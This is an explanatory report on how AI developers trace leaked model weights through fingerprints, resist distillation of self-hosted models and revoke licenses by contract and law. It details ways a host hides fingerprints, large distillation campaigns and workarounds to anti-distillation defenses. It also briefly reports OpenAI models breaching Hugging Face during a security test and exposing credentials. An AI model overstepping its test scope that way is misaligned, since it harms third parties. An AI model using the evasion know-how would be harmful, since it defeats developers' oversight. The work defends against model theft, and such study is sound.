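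Meta turned to the websites that were spreading the model. On 20 March a company acting for Meta asked GitHub, a code-sharing site, to remove a repository called llama-dl. Most copies of that repository also appeared to infringe Meta's rights, so GitHub applied the request to all 403 repositories in the network, according to its note on the notice from Meta (2023). The head of Hugging Face, the main model-sharing site, warned users not to upload the weights, Vice reported. These steps made LLaMA harder to find on well-known sites but couldn't remove it from people's computers. In June two US senators wrote to Meta that the model was "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023).

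Meta did not stop sharing models with researchers after the leak. Nellis reports in *Meta to continue releasing AI tools despite leak claims* that the company said its approach balanced "responsibility and openness".

In January 2024 an anonymous user published a model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face. On 31 January Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that it came from his company. He wrote, in a post reproduced by Dataconomy (2024), that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. The leaked file was a quantized version, which stored each weight with fewer bits, and it carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can identify a file. Mensch said it was an old model that Mistral had quickly retrained from Meta's Llama 2 to start working with a few customers. According to The Decoder, early community tests mostly found it at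 least as good as Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model at the time.

Both leaks probably came from people whom the developer or its customer had trusted with the files, and neither seems to have required an attack on any protection. The leaks are therefore good evidence of what happens after weights get out, but little evidence of how often someone would extract them from a TEE.

No comparable leak of a commercial developer's weights seems to have become public in 2025 or 2026, though other security incidents did. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) says that Anthropic accidentally released about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, in March 2026. *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* (Nolan, 2026) reported the same month that the company had also left documents in an unsecured data store. Anthropic later investigated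 a claim that outsiders had used its restricted model Claude Mythos Preview through a vendor's systems. Anthropic hosts that model, so it could still cut off such access.

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a security test. Hugging Face reported that the breach exposed internal datasets and user credentials, according to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*. Many companies store models on Hugging Face, so a developer that did the same would have to count the site, along with its own servers, among its n installations.

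The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that nobody has stolen weights. The LLaMA and miqu leaks became known because the people who leaked the models wanted others to have them, but a customer keeping a secret copy would not want to share it.

### What limits the damage

The cost of hardware keeps many outsiders from running a leaked copy of the largest models. Quantization, which OODA Loop explains is meant to let models run on less powerful computers, weakens this barrier for smaller ones. Storing each weight in four bits shrinks the insurer's 70-billion-parameter model from 140 gigabytes to 35. It then fits on two 24-gigabyte gaming graphics cards, though its answers may get somewhat worse. People can also rent bigger machines by the hour. Cost therefore wouldn't stop an organization with a modest budget.

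Lawful firms are also unlikely to run a stolen model openly, for the same reasons that most wouldn't bypass a license check. A company that sold access to one would risk a lawsuit from the developer. Hosting sites tend to comply with takedown requests, as GitHub did. The threat of lawsuits and takedowns probably protects most of the revenue that the developer gets from large companies, but it doesn't stop private use that nobody reports or use by individuals who don't fear a lawsuit.

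The thief also gets no updates, and the copy loses value as better models appear. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best models overall by 6 to 12 months. In October 2026, CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported the Chinese company Moonshot's claim that its open-weight model Kimi K3 had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch, though it still trailed the top models overall. If a firm can legally download something about as good within a year, it has little reason to risk running a stolen model. A developer worried mainly about money may therefore lose several months of sales to its less scrupulous customers, which would be painful but probably survivable.

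These limits help much less if the model has dangerous capabilities. A group that wants help making a biological weapon needs only one copy and one server, doesn't mind breaking the law, and can do without updates. CBS News reports that Anthropic banned accounts after finding that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Anthropic could do this because it hosts the model, but a developer can't see what people ask an extracted copy. The copy's holder can also train it to stop refusing requests, as people have already done with thousands of open-weight models, according to Casper and colleagues.

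This danger may be temporary, because a stolen copy adds little to the risk once anyone can download an open-weight model with the same dangerous ability. By the estimate above, that might take 6 to 12 months. But a general estimate doesn't show when a particular dangerous ability will become available. Casper and colleagues describe research in which filtering the training data greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological risks, although filtering did not work when others tried it on gpt-oss. If the developers of open models learn to filter well, a stolen model that still has the knowledge could remain unusually dangerous for years. Even a few months could be enough time for someone who already has a plan to use the stolen model.

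### Telling the copies apart

After an extraction, the developer can still try to trace the copy, mainly with a fingerprint hidden in the model. Proving that the model belongs to the developer is easier than proving which customer leaked it. To identify the customer, every copy needs a different fingerprint, as *Traceable Black-box Watermarks for Federated Learning* (2025) points out. Encrypting each customer's copy with a different key doesn't help, because the decrypted weights are identical.

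A developer can give each copy a string of bits that identifies both the model's owner and the copy's recipient. *FedOT* (2026) does this for image generators that several organizations train together. The owner's part comes first and is the same in every copy. The rest differs by recipient, and the owner traces a copy by finding the recipient whose bits match best. Eight bits are enough to number 200 installations, though a developer would add more to allow for errors.

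The developer can also label each customer's copy by changing the weights without changing what the model does. If it swaps two neurons in a layer, together with all their connections, the output stays the same. Ten neurons can be arranged in about 3.6 million different orders, more than enough to give every customer a unique one. The thesis *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) describes this method for large language models, along with a similar one that scales some weights up and others down to compensate. Neither needs any training. But the developer has to see the weights to read the label, and a thief who knows about the method can remove it by shuffling the neurons again.

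#### Secret questions with unusual answers

A developer that can only send questions to a model it suspects is a copy of its own needs a fingerprint in the model's answers. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) train a model to give particular answers to secret questions. They choose answers that are sensible but uncommon. Suppose the model would continue "The best thing about autumn is the" with "leaves" 50% of the time, "colors" 25% and "weather" 10%. The method skips these three words because together they cover at least 80% of the probability. It picks one of the next three most likely words at random, say "smell", and trains the model to give that answer.

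Another model might also say "smell", so the developer has to ask many questions. If it asks M questions, chose each answer from k candidates, and finds m matches, the chance that an unrelated model would do as well is at most

exp(−(2/M)(m − M/k)²).

With 100 questions, three candidates and 60 matches, the bound is less than one in a million. This holds only if the developer has kept its random choices secret. The developer must also assume that each question becomes public once used, because a thief could then block it. It therefore needs a large supply of questions. Nasery and colleagues put 24,576 fingerprints into a model with 8 billion parameters without much loss of quality.

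To trace a leak, the developer gives each secret question to a random selection of the copies. With 2,048 questions and a 24.3% chance that a copy receives any given one, the insurer's copy would contain about 498. The developer asks the suspicious model all 2,048 questions and, each time it gives the expected answer, adds a point to every customer whose copy contains that question. If the model is the insurer's, the insurer scores about 498 and any other customer about 121.

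To avoid being identified, several customers could pool their copies, compare the answers and hide any that differ. In simulations with 2,048 copies and three colluding customers, Nasery and colleagues identified at least one colluder almost every time when they used more than 2,048 questions. Larger coalitions are much harder to catch. In the researchers' worst-case bound, the number of questions needed for K colluders grows in proportion to 2^K × K^(K+1), so five colluders would require about 770 times as many questions as three. Running five copies costs five times as much as running one, so the researchers expect coalitions to stay small.

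### How well fingerprints survive

Fine-tuning removes some fingerprints. When Nasery and colleagues inserted 1,024 fingerprints into a model and fine-tuned it on a standard set of instructions, 77% survived, compared with 8.9% for an older design with random answers. When they inserted 8,192, just over 60% survived. If the insurer's copy lost 40% of its fingerprints at random, it would score about 299 and other customers would score about 73, so tracing would still work.

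Newer methods have even better reported results. In *The Shape of Ownership*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a model to end its answers to mathematical or medical questions with sentences built in certain ways. The developer asks 100 ordinary questions and claims the model if more than 22 answers fit the pattern. The test succeeded in all 57 combinations of fingerprinted models and conditions, which included fine-tuning, quantization and pruning (deleting less important weights). These models were small, and the test proves only ownership, so the developer would need a different pattern for each customer to trace a leak.

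Merging, which combines the weights of several models, often by averaging them, has received less attention. Averaging a fingerprinted copy equally with a related model without the fingerprint halves the changes the fingerprint made to the weights, so the merged model may no longer give the unusual answer. *EverTracer* (2025) reports good results for its own fingerprint but describes its tests of merging and pruning as limited in scope. It also leaves open whether the fingerprint would survive methods designed to erase it.

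Other tests compare the internal workings of two models without needing a fingerprint. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), one such method gave nearly perfect similarity scores for models and their fine-tuned descendants. This is useful for proving that a model is stolen, but it can't identify which customer's copy was stolen, because all 200 copies come from the same original.

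A thief who tries to avoid detection is much harder to catch than one who only fine-tunes the model. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, tested ten fingerprinting methods against someone who has the weights and offers the model as an online service. The service could suppress suspiciously confident answers or refuse strange questions. For eight of the methods, every fingerprint question failed to reveal the model, and for the other two, 94% and 65% failed. The eight included the team's own method from a few months earlier and MergePrint, a method designed to survive merging. In most cases the service remained nearly as useful to ordinary customers.

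This also weakens the result about colluding customers. That result assumes that when all the pooled copies give the same answer, the coalition has to pass that answer on. The later experiments show that even a host with one copy can often hide the answer.

The developer's chances therefore depend on where the copy turns up:

| Where the copy is | What the developer can test | Chance of tracing it |
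|---|---|---|
| Published as a file | Weights and answers | Good, unless the leaker has removed the fingerprint |
| Behind an online service | Answers only | Poor if the operator is trying to hide it |
| On a private network | Nothing | None, unless somebody reports it |

### What tracing achieves

Tracing can embarrass people who care about their reputation. Nasery and colleagues report that the makers of Llama3-V withdrew the model in 2024 after outsiders tested its answers and found that it was an unacknowledged version of another model.

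If the developer traces a leak to the insurer, it can refuse to renew the insurer's other leases, stop sending it new models and claim damages. But the fingerprint identifies only the installation, so it can't show whether the insurer copied the model deliberately or somebody stole it. The insurer could also reply that one of the developer's employees might have leaked the fingerprinted copy, since the developer made it. To answer that, the developer would need records of who had access to each copy.

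Fingerprints may be more useful for deterring leaks than for responding to them. An employee like the one at Mistral's customer might hesitate if warned that the file could be traced to his company. If such warnings halved p from 0.5% to 0.25%, the chance of at least one extraction from 200 installations would fall from 63% to 39% a year. Warnings would have less effect on a spy or a thief, since the fingerprint would lead to the insurer rather than to them. Tracing can't recover copies that are already in circulation. Mensch knew within days where miqu had come from, but he couldn't delete it from the computers of people who had downloaded it.

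## Copying a sealed model by training another on its outputs

A fingerprint hidden in the weights helps only when somebody has copied the weights. The insurer could instead leave the weights inside the confidential VM, save the model's answers, and train a second model on them. Training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) is called distillation, and developers routinely use it to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models.

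Encryption can't prevent this kind of copying, because the insurer has paid for the answers and needs to read them. The processor keeps the weights secret, but each answer leaves the VM as unencrypted text. *Hardware-Rooted PUF Fingerprinting for Device-Level Traceability in Knowledge Distillation* (Lyu et al., 2026) notes that somebody who can query a deployed teacher, the model being copied, can reproduce its behavior without seeing its weights or design.

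### What the student learns from

In the simplest version, the insurer collects claims, stores the teacher's answer to each one, and fine-tunes an open-weight model on the pairs. A richer version also uses the teacher's probabilities. Before a language model picks a word, it computes a score z for every candidate. It turns the scores into probabilities with

p_i = exp(z_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j/τ),

where the temperature τ controls how evenly the probability spreads.

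Suppose the model has to approve a claim, refer it to a specialist or reject it, and its scores for these options are 4, 2 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. At a temperature of 2, they are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The student learns more from each claim if it sees the probabilities instead of only the answer "approve", because they also show that referral was a serious alternative and rejection wasn't.

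Mohanty, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *DistilLock*, give the usual training formula:

loss = α CE(y, q_S) + β KL(q_T, q_S).

The first term measures the student's error against a known correct answer y. The second measures how far the student's probabilities q_S are from the teacher's, q_T, with the temperature applied to both. The weights α and β set how much each term counts. An insurer that has only the teacher's text can use that text as y and drop the second term.

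### Campaigns against hosted models

The evidence of large-scale distillation comes from models that developers host themselves. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. It says the companies bought access from resellers that spread the traffic over many accounts, and one reseller ran more than 20,000 at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

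Later accusations involved larger numbers. In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million Claude responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). In September, a joint advisory by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies. MeriTalk reports that the companies had extracted billions of tokens over millions of interactions since at least late 2024.

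OpenAI made similar accusations but at first gave no volumes. In a February memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives, it said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation, according to The News International. The memo also mentioned "new, obfuscated methods" of getting past OpenAI's defenses (Taipei Times, 2026). On 30 September, OpenAI said it had disrupted a campaign that involved more than 15,000 users and sought its models' hidden reasoning. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports that OpenAI linked the core group to Moonshot.

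Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, and China's government has rejected the American claims. Fortune (2026) describes a dispute over when distillation stops being standard industry practice and becomes wrongdoing. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) mentions a claim that the American company Thinking Machines generated early training data with other developers' models, including one of Moonshot's.

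Anthropic can count requests in its own logs, so the volumes it reports are probably roughly right. Outsiders have a harder time checking who was behind the accounts. The accusers compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic uses the campaigns as an argument for restricting chip exports to China. The counts are weak evidence of how much the resulting models gained, because the same companies also train on other data.

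### A month on the customer's own server

Anthropic traced these campaigns through internet addresses, payment methods, request records and the coordinated timing of accounts, and could then ban the accounts. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that newer methods had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. IBTimes UK reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot then turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, though the evidence comes mostly from anonymous sources.

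The developer of the insurer's model has none of these tools. The insurer has one license, and there is no account to ban. Its questions never leave the building, and NVIDIA deliberately designed the system so that the developer can't read them. If the insurer pays a flat fee, as buyers of Cirrascale's appliance can, its only added expense for extra questions is electricity.

Suppose an eight-GPU server produces 2,000 tokens a second. This rate is an assumption for easy arithmetic, and the results scale with it. In 30 days the server would produce

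2,000 × 86,400 × 30 ≈ 5.2 billion tokens.

The table compares this output with the experiment in *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) and with the campaigns that Anthropic reported. It uses an assumed 1,000 tokens per exchange for the campaigns and the maximum of 4,096 tokens per answer for the experiment.

| Data set | Exchanges | Tokens | Time on one server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang's training set | 10,000 | At most 41 million | 5.7 hours |
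| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 150 million | 21 hours |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 3.4 billion | 20 days |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 13 billion | 75 days |
| Operators linked to Alibaba | 28 million | 28 billion | 162 days |

Exchanges in which Claude wrote programs may have been much longer than 1,000 tokens, which would make the last four times proportionally longer. Even so, the insurer's four servers could match the largest reported campaign in about six weeks, without any fraudulent accounts.

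A customer can also keep collecting outputs until the lease runs out. Under the weekly lease, which can take nine days to stop a model, one server could still produce about 1.6 billion tokens after the developer decided to revoke, or 38 times Jiang's training set. Under an hourly lease without a grace period, all four servers could produce at most 29 million tokens. A developer that expects a dispute therefore has another reason to keep leases short and to avoid announcing a revocation in advance.

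### What a student gains and what it misses

Jiang trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 answers that Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, gave to math, coding and general questions. The training did not use Qwen3-14B's output probabilities. The smaller model then solved 67.8% of 500 competition math problems and 91.5% of a set of coding problems, and it scored 8.20 out of 10 for conversation.

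These scores overstate what the teacher passed on. Jiang deliberately chose a student that was already capable, so some of its score, especially in coding, may reflect ability it had before the training. Mohanty and colleagues compared students before and after distillation and found that two small ones improved on tests of common sense, but those tests are very different from the work commercial models do.

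Distilled models may look better on tests than they are in general use. According to ASIS International, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, wrote in a memo that foreign companies could use distillation to release products that appear comparable on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. A student is trained only on the kinds of questions its owner asked the teacher. If the insurer asked only about car and household claims, its student would learn little about marine insurance, even if the teacher handles it well.

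The student may also lack the teacher's safeguards. Anthropic says illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep protections such as those that stop people from using AI to develop bioweapons. This is plausible, since a student learns to refuse dangerous requests only if its training includes refusals, but Anthropic gives no measurements to support the claim.

An insurer that wants to keep reading claims needs far less than a company trying to match Claude. It also doesn't need to collect special training data, because its claims archive grows by 240,000 answers a year, all on the task the student model has to do. If the developer cut the insurer off, the insurer would still have that archive.

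### Defenses inside the sealed machine

The developer can build limits into the VM image, where the insurer's administrators can't remove them.

A token allowance, one way to make permission expire, also limits how much training data a customer can collect. The insurer in the earlier example, with 90 million tokens a month, would need 12 years to produce as much as MiniMax allegedly did. But its normal work uses 60 million, so the remaining 30 million would cover a training set like Jiang's within two months. Protection improves only slowly as the allowance shrinks, according to the formula from Cheng and colleagues. An allowance therefore protects much better against a broad copy of the model than against one that only reads claims.

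#### Hiding the probabilities

The VM could return only text, without the probabilities. This might inconvenience an honest insurer that uses the probabilities to send doubtful claims to a person, although the VM could still report a rough level of confidence.

The developer could also add noise to the probabilities. *Un-Distillable LLMs via Entropy-Perturbed Logits* derives a minimum error for any student that learns from disturbed probabilities, and this minimum grows at least as fast as the square of the disturbance. But a student that learns from text, such as Jiang's, doesn't use the probabilities, and Li, Tan and colleagues point out in *DOGe* that defenses of this kind fail against it.

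#### Spotting the pattern without exporting data

A program inside the VM could look for signs of distillation and send the developer only a warning when the lease is renewed, so the insurer's claims would stay in the building. The insurer would probably want to inspect the program before accepting this, since it couldn't otherwise tell what the warning contained.

Honest use of a self-hosted model looks much like distillation. The signs Anthropic describes are a huge volume of requests in a few areas, highly repetitive prompts and content useful for training. An insurer that sends 20,000 claims a month through the same template shows at least the first two. The program could instead look for requests unrelated to insurance, or for thousands of invented problems. That might catch an attempt to copy the model's general abilities, but the insurer could train a claims reader entirely on real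 claims without triggering a warning. A customer could also divide its questions among several servers or restart the VM to clear the program's memory. No one seems to have published tests of such a detector on customers' machines.

#### Changing the answers

Jiang tested nine settings of four defenses that alter or shorten the teacher's answers. The last column of the table shows how each would affect an honest insurer.

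| Defense | Effect on Jiang's student | Cost to the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording every answer | Almost none, and 69.4% on math at the strongest setting | Extra computing, and a risk that the rewording changes the meaning |
| Wrong answers to 5–30% of questions | Conversation score fell to 7.63 at 30%, with math and coding about the same | 1,000 to 6,000 wrong answers a month |
| Removing the worked steps | Math fell from 67.8% to 31.4%, with no loss in coding | Staff can't see why the model reached a result |
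| Cutting answers at 512 or 1,024 tokens | Kept at least 93% of each score | Long reports end in the middle |

Removing the worked steps was the only defense that had much effect, and only in math. Jiang's student model trained on every answer without filtering. A more careful customer could ask each question several times and discard answers that disagree, so the other defenses would probably work no better there. But the teacher and student came from the same family of models, and a defense might work better when they are less alike.

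Newer methods try more directly to keep the student from learning. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) rewrites the teacher's reasoning to make it less useful for training while keeping the answers correct. It reports that simple rewriting instructions strongly blocked distillation and even improved the teacher's performance. This conflicts with Jiang's result for rewording, perhaps because Jiang's rewording program was not instructed to make the text hard to learn from.

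*Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) instructs the teacher to change its style. In one variant, the model first discusses an unrelated subject, such as cooking or meteorology, dismisses it, and then solves the problem. An honest user would have to wait for the extra text and perhaps read it.

The insurer could get around either method by training only on final answers, which may be enough for reading claims. It could also have another model clean up the reasoning before training on it. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the American agencies' advisory describes distillers who checked whether a provider had altered its model to hinder them.

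*Answer-then-Edit* (2026) avoids most of the harm to honest users by showing authorized users the original reasoning and everyone else an edited version. This distinction does not help with a self-hosted model, because the insurer is both the authorized user and the party that might copy the model.

Secret changes to a model's answers could also anger customers who discover them. Anthropic apologized for releasing Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that users couldn't see, calling this "the wrong tradeoff" (quoted in Willison, 2026). A bank or insurer would probably be harder to placate if it found that its supplier had deliberately made answers worse, since it may have to justify those answers to a regulator.

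### Selling the right to distill

A developer could instead allow distillation and try to control it. In DistilLock, the customer trains its student on its own device, with its own data, and uses a teacher whose weights it can't read. Most of the work runs on an ordinary GPU. Before delivery, the developer scrambles the order of the teacher's weights with a secret reordering π. In simplified form, a layer with input x and weights W should compute xW. The GPU holds only πᵀW, where πᵀ reverses the reordering. A small program in the TEE applies the same reordering to the input, so that the GPU computes

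(xπ)(πᵀW) = xW,

because the two cancel. Without the TEE's help, the teacher produces random scores, and students that trained on them got much worse.

The trusted execution environment (TEE) did at most about 1.1% of the computing in two models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Mohanty and colleagues also tested attackers who trained the scrambled weights on labeled examples. On average, these attackers were 0.98 times as accurate as attackers who started from random weights, while attackers who had the real weights were 1.69 times as accurate. The design assumes that nobody can break into the TEE, which is a shaky assumption when the customer owns the machine.

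DistilLock can't let a customer use the model without also letting them copy it. The teacher answers correctly only when the TEE permits it, but the customer can train a student on any correct answers, even if the permission was for another purpose. A developer could make the TEE accept only an agreed list of questions or a fixed number of them, but neither restriction would control what the customer does with the student, which trains and runs outside the TEE. The developer would in effect be selling a smaller model outright and should price it accordingly.

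### When the replacement is the customer's own model

Suppose the insurer spends the spring training a student on the sealed model's outputs, and the developer revokes the insurer's access in June. The broker refuses the key, the leases run out, and every copy of the developer's weights is unusable within nine days, so the revocation is a complete success by the two measures. The insurer then switches its claims software to the student, which runs on the same GPUs, contains none of the developer's weights and needs no key.

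Revocation still leaves the customer worse off, because the student will probably handle unusual claims less well than the teacher and can't learn from it how to apply next year's rules. In a dispute about unpaid fees, that may be a modest penalty, since most of the work is routine claims.

Whether a student inherits a safety fault from its teacher depends on the fault. If the developer revoked the teacher because it wrongly rejected insurance claims from certain groups of people, a student trained on those decisions has probably learned to reject them too, and revoking the teacher doesn't stop the student. If the teacher could help people make weapons, a student trained only on insurance claims is unlikely to have learned that, so revoking the teacher removes most of the danger. A customer that wanted to copy the dangerous ability would have had to ask the teacher for it deliberately, and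 the developer couldn't see such requests inside a sealed VM.

A watermark in the teacher's answers can sometimes pass into the student. According to the paper that proposed it, trace rewriting lets a developer recognize such a student without false alarms, and Lyu et al. propose a way to trace a student to the particular device whose outputs trained it. Both methods require the student's answers, which the developer can't get while the student runs on the insurer's private network. The developer would therefore have to rely on a contract that bans distillation.

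## Ending the license by contract and law when the technique fails

A contract can forbid uses that encryption can't prevent, such as training a second model on the first one's answers. If the insurer keeps running a copy that no longer needs a key, the developer can sue under the contract, and a court can order the insurer to stop. The contract also largely determines whether the developer may use its technical controls at all. A supplier that shuts down a customer's software without the right to do so may have to pay damages, even if the customer owes it money.

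### From the notice to the certificate

Suppose the insurer's contract lets the developer end the license for unpaid fees or forbidden uses. On 1 June, the developer sends a notice naming the breach, and the insurer has 30 days to fix it. If it doesn't, the license ends on 1 July. The insurer then has ten days to stop running the model, delete every copy and send a certificate of deletion signed by a manager. The process takes up to 40 days.

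Giving a customer thirty days to correct a breach is reasonable for a late payment but not for a dangerous fault in the model, which the customer didn't cause and can't repair. To revoke for safety reasons, a developer needs a separate clause that lets it suspend the license immediately without claiming that the customer breached it.

The licenses that developers publish with downloadable models are much shorter than this:

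| License | When it ends | What the user must do then |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's license for Llama 3 | Meta may end it for any breach, and it ends automatically for a user who sues Meta claiming that Llama infringes the user's rights | Stop using the Llama materials and delete them |
| Mistral's research license | Mistral may end it for a breach | Stop using the models and anything derived from them, and delete all copies |
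| OpenRAIL-M, the license that came with the image generator Stable Diffusion | No general termination clause, and the copyright license is irrevocable | Accept that the licensor may restrict use that violates the license |
| Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license | Copyright license is irrevocable | Nothing |

Meta can end the Llama license only for a breach. If Meta found a dangerous fault in Llama 3, a user who had complied with the license could lawfully keep running the model. The license also does not require users to certify that they have deleted the model or give Meta the right to inspect their machines.

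The OpenRAIL-M license gives the licensor the right to restrict forbidden uses "remotely or otherwise", but Stable Diffusion's weights contain nothing that the licensor could use to do this. The licenses of most popular open models don't include this right. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 61.4% of the top 500 models use permissive licenses, including 223 that use Apache 2.0.

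The insurer would need a different contract. Mistral's research license, for example, excludes commercial use. Companies that sell models for self-hosting usually negotiate terms with each customer and keep them private. A negotiated contract can include the certificate and the audit that Meta's license lacks.

The insurer's manager could sign a certificate in good faith without knowing about the engineer's forgotten copy, so the developer should ask for a list of the machines and backups that staff checked, and how they checked them. Even a false certificate helps the developer later, because a manager who signed one can't easily claim that the insurer overlooked the end date.

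An audit clause lets the developer or an independent firm inspect the insurer's systems. It has to stay in force after the license ends, when the developer will most want to use it. Even then, an auditor can check the machines the insurer shows her but can't rule out a hidden copy of the model on a portable drive.

If the insurer keeps using the model, the developer can claim damages, but it must prove how much it lost unless the contract fixes a sum for each day until the certificate arrives. American courts generally enforce such a sum if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss, but not if it is a penalty. If the insurer handles 20,000 claims a month and reading each one by hand costs it $5 more than using the model, losing the model costs it $100,000 a month. With agreed damages of $50,000 a month, breaking the contract would be cheaper than obeying it.

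The developer can also ask a court for an injunction, an order to stop using the model. An injunction is usually a stronger threat than damages because someone who disobeys it risks fines or worse. Virginia's law on software contracts is unusually detailed, and the *Remedies* section of its code lets a party combine remedies as long as it doesn't recover twice for the same loss.

Henderson and Lemley (2024) found in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that developers had suspended some accounts but had never sought damages or an injunction to enforce their terms. Stable Diffusion's license, for instance, bans uses that many people have openly engaged in, but its developers had not sued them.

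### When a vendor may switch the software off itself

When a supplier enforces its rights by technical means instead of going to court, lawyers call it electronic self-help. Two American rulings from 1991 reached opposite results on it.

In *American Computer v. Jack Farrell Implement Co* (1991), a federal court in Minnesota ruled that the computer company ADP had a legal right to deactivate software it had licensed to Farrell, a farm-equipment dealer that had stopped paying its license fees. On 30 June 1987, ADP warned that it would end its services on 8 July unless Farrell paid. It deactivated the software on 8 July and promptly turned it back on after Farrell paid. The court reasoned that the contract let ADP cancel the license if the customer defaulted, that ADP still owned the software, and that Farrell knew nonpayment would end the service. The court also rejected Farrell's claim that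 ADP had illegally accessed its data, because Farrell had agreed to give ADP access.

According to ADP, Farrell then unplugged its modem and kept using the software without paying. Without the connection, ADP could no longer deactivate the software. An insurer that blocks traffic to its model's developer would be doing the same thing as Farrell.

The Missouri Court of Appeals reached the opposite result in *Clayton X-Ray v. Professional Systems* (1991). Clayton, which sold X-ray equipment, owed Professional Systems about $11,600 for a computer system. The supplier sent an employee to Clayton on the pretext of making program changes, and he installed a program that locked the system on 31 October 1986 and displayed a message to call about the bill. Clayton couldn't reach its business records until it found a former employee of the supplier who could undo the lock. The jury awarded Clayton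 $1,050 for its loss and $10,000 in punitive damages, and the appeals court upheld both because the supplier had no legal right to lock the system. The supplier won the $10,000 that Clayton still owed on the system, but this was less than the $11,050 it had to pay for the lock. It also had to pay $60,000 for faults in the software.

ADP relied on a contract and gave eight days' warning, whereas Professional Systems had no contractual right and deceived its customer. These are old rulings under the law of two states, and they don't resolve cases in between, such as when a contract allows a lock but the supplier gives no warning. The cosmetics company Revlon accused its software supplier Logisticon of sabotage in 1990, but they settled out of court without a ruling.

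#### Virginia's rules

Virginia and Maryland have adopted the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA), a model law for software contracts that sets out what a supplier must do when ending a license. Iowa, North Carolina and West Virginia passed laws to keep it from applying to their residents, as the law firm Wiggin and Dana reported in *Recent Amendments to the Uniform Computer Information Transaction Act* (2003). UCITA therefore governs few contracts, but a cautious developer could follow its rules anywhere.

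The Code of Virginia's *Limitations on electronic self-help* requires the customer to agree separately to a clause that allows self-help, so signing the whole license isn't enough. Before using self-help, the supplier must give 45 days' notice to a person the customer has named, describe the breach, and say whom to contact about it. If the notice reached the insurer on 1 June, the developer could send a shutdown command on 16 July at the earliest.

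If the customer replies within those 45 days with a good-faith description of the losses it expects, and the shutdown turns out to be wrongful, the developer may have to pay for indirect losses too, even if the license excludes them. The developer can't use self-help if it has reason to know that the shutdown would seriously harm public health or safety. This could prevent it from switching off a faulty model in a hospital without going to court, even if the model itself endangers patients.

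A different rule covers software that stops by itself. The Code of Virginia's *Electronic regulation of performance* calls this an automatic restraint and allows it if the contract authorizes it. The restraint may also stop use after the agreed period or number of uses. The 45-day rule applies to affirmative acts against a customer in breach. The statute excludes from those acts a restraint that operates automatically whether or not there has been a breach, and a refusal to stop such a restraint or reverse its effect.

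A lease on a model's key fits this description well. It expires for every customer, honest or not, and a developer that refuses a renewal merely lets it run out. Cohen (1998) noted in *Copyright and the Jurisprudence of Self-Help* that an earlier draft of these rules gave suppliers broad rights both to retaliate after a breach and to block unauthorized use in advance. A lease blocks use in advance, though refusing to renew one customer's lease because of a breach is partly retaliation. The table compares the two ways of stopping the insurer's model under Virginia law.

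| | Letting the weekly lease run out | Sending a shutdown command after a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | A clause in the contract | Separate consent to the clause |
| Notice | Reasonable notice, if the developer ends the contract early | 45 days |
| Standard products sold on the mass market | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Model stops, if the developer acts on 1 June | By 10 June | 16 July or later |

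A court might disagree with the first column. The insurer could argue that it had paid for a license until 31 December, that every other customer received its renewals, and that refusing it one was effectively an act against it. No court seems to have ruled on this for leased model keys. The developer would have a stronger case if the contract stated that each lease is a separate permission and that the developer may refuse the next one on listed grounds.

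The same reasoning affects how developers should design the lease agent. An agent that shuts the model down as soon as it receives a signed refusal stops the model sooner, but it makes the refusal look much more like a shutdown command. If the contract doesn't include consent to self-help, the developer may have to wait for the lease to expire.

Virginia's rules on automatic restraints also bar a supplier from blocking a customer's access to its own data, as Professional Systems did to Clayton. A protected VM could easily do this by accident. If the insurer's past claims decisions were in the VM's encrypted storage and the agent erased the storage key along with the model's key, the insurer would lose those records. The developer should keep the customer's data outside that storage or give the customer a way to export it after the model stops.

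A developer that physically recovers its copy, without force or electronic self-help, may erase it. This is useful for appliances, which somebody has to collect anyway, but the customer has to let the collector in.

#### A German comparison

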